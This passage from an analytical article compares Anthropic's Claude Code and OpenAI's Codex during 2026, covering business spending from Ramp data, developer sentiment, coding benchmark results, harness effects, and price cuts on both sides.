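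Many businesses paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. In October, 56.8% of Ramp's businesses paid for some AI product. The shares that paid Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% must have paid both, or at least 64% of Anthropic's customers and 70% of OpenAI's. For most of these firms, Codex and Claude Code are competing over how much of the work each gets.

Spending is a better guide to that, and in October token spending grew slightly faster at OpenAI (2.1%) than at Anthropic (0.5%). These growth rates cover a single month and don't show which company received more. The top 1% of businesses in the sample account for 80% of what Ramp's customers pay the two companies. They spend a median of $10,200 per employee each month, compared with $16.32 for the median business. A few hundred firms could therefore reverse the ranking by revenue without noticeably changing the adoption figures.

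Engineering teams still accounted for 72% of the portion of this spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, though their spending had fallen from its summer peak even as they used AI more. Customer service teams' share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian thinks these teams will often prefer cheap, fast models, which would help whichever company can sell a decent agent for less.

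### What developers preferred

Asplund argued in the spring that OpenAI had "reclaimed the lead in developer workflows". He pointed to GPT-5.5, which had retaken the top places on coding tests, and to Codex's growth to 4 million weekly users. He also noted that OpenAI could sell Codex through consultancies such as Accenture and PwC. These are good reasons to think developers were interested in Codex, but they don't show that Codex had overtaken Claude Code, whose estimated revenue quadrupled between February and the end of April.

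Evidence from inside companies favoured Claude Code. The Information interviewed several businesses in late July and found that many engineers didn't want to give up Claude Code even though it was becoming more expensive, 虎嗅网 reports. At Workato, which makes automation software, Claude Code accounted for 80% of AI coding tool use and Codex for 20%. Weave, which tracks more than 200 companies, found that Claude Code's cost per user more than doubled in the first half of the year while the number of active users tripled. These figures imply that total spending on Claude Code rose more than sixfold, in line with TickerTrends' estimates.

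Workato is only one company, and Weave's figures end before GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July. Opinion moved towards OpenAI after that release. GPT-5.6 Sol reached second place on the agent leaderboard of Arena, a site that ranks models, after 7,800 real tasks. 董 wrote that many developers again saw OpenAI as the leader in AI coding. OpenAI followed GPT-5.6 with GPT-6 Astra in September.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, thought Anthropic had a poor third quarter for much the same reason. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that people disliked three Claude models in a row, Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and that Astra was impressive. He also mentioned concerns about how Anthropic retained the data of customers who used its Fable models.

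Mowshowitz changed his advice in November. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recommended Anthropic's newest model for long, difficult tasks that people might previously have given to Astra, and the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday work. He is one commentator, and his readers are keener on new models than most programmers are. But the sequence fits Asplund's view that developers move to whichever company has the best recent model, then move back.

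Surveys of these tools quickly go out of date. More than 30,000 people answered Stack Overflow's annual developer survey over seven weeks, according to the company's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). The results came out on 6 October, a month before Fable 5.2.

### How good the work is

Many coding tests give the agent a detailed specification and check whether the program runs. A change can pass these tests even if a careful programmer would reject it, for example because it ignores the project's conventions or duplicates existing code. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a test designed to catch such changes. More than 20 experienced open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, and criteria for judging whether they would merge the result. They spent over 40 hours on each task.

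Some of these criteria are blocking, so a solution that fails one scores zero. Others concern thoroughness. For example, if the request mentions a bug in one function and a similar function has the same bug, an agent that fixes only the first has done what the user asked, but a good colleague would have fixed both. The final score is a weighted total of the criteria, so a score of 45% doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45% of the changes.

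In October Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. No other company's model in the published comparison reached 30%. The two had been closer on the previous version of the test, at 54.6% and 53.3%. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, doesn't seem to have tilted the test in its favour, since its own model, SWE-2, scored only 23.9%.

Two independent groups reached a similar ranking. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's overall index but trailed it in software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) tested each company's model in that company's own product, the way people use it.

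| Test | Best Claude result | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 45.5% (Opus 5.5) | 42.8% |
| Epoch AI's software engineering index | 167 (Fable 5.1) | 164 |
| Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index | 70 (Fable 5.1 in Claude Code) | 67 (in Codex) |

Claude led by a small margin in all three rows. The scales differ, so a gap of about three points doesn't mean the same thing in each.

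Codex had the advantage on cost. In September, GPT-6 Astra in Codex matched the score of the older Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code at less than half the cost per task. It used about a fifth as many tokens as Claude Opus 5 did at a high effort level. A company with a fixed budget could reasonably prefer an agent that scores three points lower but completes twice as many tasks.

Both companies have since released newer models. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, the highest result in the comparison that accompanied *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic chose what to include in that comparison and published it on 9 November, before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

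OpenAI's new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, made the company more competitive overall but did not improve its coding score. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked the model second only to Fable 5.2 on general ability, but in Codex it did no better than GPT-6 Astra on the Coding Agent Index. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower than its predecessor, mainly because it more often left important facts out of its answers to questions about code. On this evidence, Anthropic had the better coding agent at the end of November, although OpenAI's agents were better value, with some of the best scores available for their cost.

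### Model or harness?

Artificial Analysis scores a model and its harness together, so its index alone can't show whether Fable 5.1 was a better model or Claude Code was a better harness. Fable 5.1 also led Epoch AI's index, which compares models, so the model probably explains at least some of Claude Code's lead. A direct test of the harnesses would run the same model in both.

In September, OpenAI changed the Codex harness and the model together, which made their effects harder to separate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement says that the updated harness and new model completed tasks 1.9 times as fast as before on a test of web browsing, but it doesn't say how much each contributed. That makes the April update harder to judge, because it was almost entirely a change to the app and its harness. Faster computer use in September could owe something to that work, or it could come from a model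 that needs fewer steps.

Harnesses can greatly change how an agent uses its tokens. 董 describes Devin Fusion, a Cognition product in which Claude Fable 5 directs the work. Fable edited no code itself in 81% of the runs it led. Fable was expensive, but dividing the work this way could make a whole task cheaper than giving it to Claude Opus 4.8.

### How Anthropic responded

Anthropic's quickest response came in July. Within hours of OpenAI's announcement that Codex and ChatGPT Work had 7 million users, Anthropic extended its promotional pricing for Fable 5 to 19 July, 董 reported. It also extended the 50% increase in Claude Code's weekly limits introduced in May. The timing suggests a reaction to OpenAI, but Anthropic had to end or extend these temporary offers at some point anyway.

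Anthropic also applied the Claude Code approach to more kinds of work. In June it launched Claude Tag for product, customer service and data teams, and called it an evolution of Claude Code. OpenAI was pursuing the same customers with ChatGPT Work.

By November the companies were competing openly on price. *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Anthropic had set Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% below GPT-6 Astra, and that the new model produced text up to 30% faster than the previous one. OpenAI matched those prices almost at once with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* added that the new models needed fewer output tokens, so subscribers could do more before they reached their limits.

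OpenAI also cut the price of cached input from $1 to $0.40 per million tokens, which matters more for coding agents. In the twenty-call task described earlier, 532,000 of the 580,000 input tokens are repeats, which are billed at the cached price if caching always works. Excluding any charge for storing text in the cache, the input would have cost about $1.01 with GPT-6 Astra and costs about $0.60 with GPT-6.2 Astra. That is a cut of about 40%, twice the cut in the advertised price.

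Anthropic is also buying far more computing power, after a shortage forced it to tighten limits in the spring. According to EconoTimes, its filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, with about half due by the end of 2030. The total is 11 times Anthropic's annualised revenue in October. Nolan reports that its costs jumped in the third quarter and it returned to an operating loss, so it may not be able to keep cutting prices and raising limits for long.

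The two companies also face a growing third competitor, SpaceXAI. In October, 6.3% of Ramp's businesses paid SpaceXAI. Its parent, SpaceX, bought the coding tool Cursor and renamed it Grok Build.

### The case for each side

The best argument that Codex caught up is its progress since January, when Asplund estimated that it had less than half as many users as Claude Code. By the autumn, Codex scored about three points lower than Claude Code on a coding test but cost much less per task. OpenAI was growing as fast as Anthropic and, with partner sales counted in full, earned about as much in September. Anthropic then lowered the price of its best model, which suggests that it took the competition seriously.

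However, most of OpenAI's reported gains are for ChatGPT or the whole company. The 35 million users include people who use only ChatGPT Work, and TickerTrends calculates its Codex figure as a fixed share of enterprise revenue. Evidence that separates the two products mostly favours Claude Code, including the evidence from Workato and the Coding Agent Index. Anthropic's price cut isn't a clear sign of weakness, because AI prices were falling everywhere. Ramp's customers paid 21% less per token in October than in September.

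The first case is stronger on the product, and the second is stronger on revenue and business customers. In both, the April update explains little of Codex's progress. Codex made its clearest gains after July, when OpenAI had better models and had put Codex in front of ChatGPT's users.
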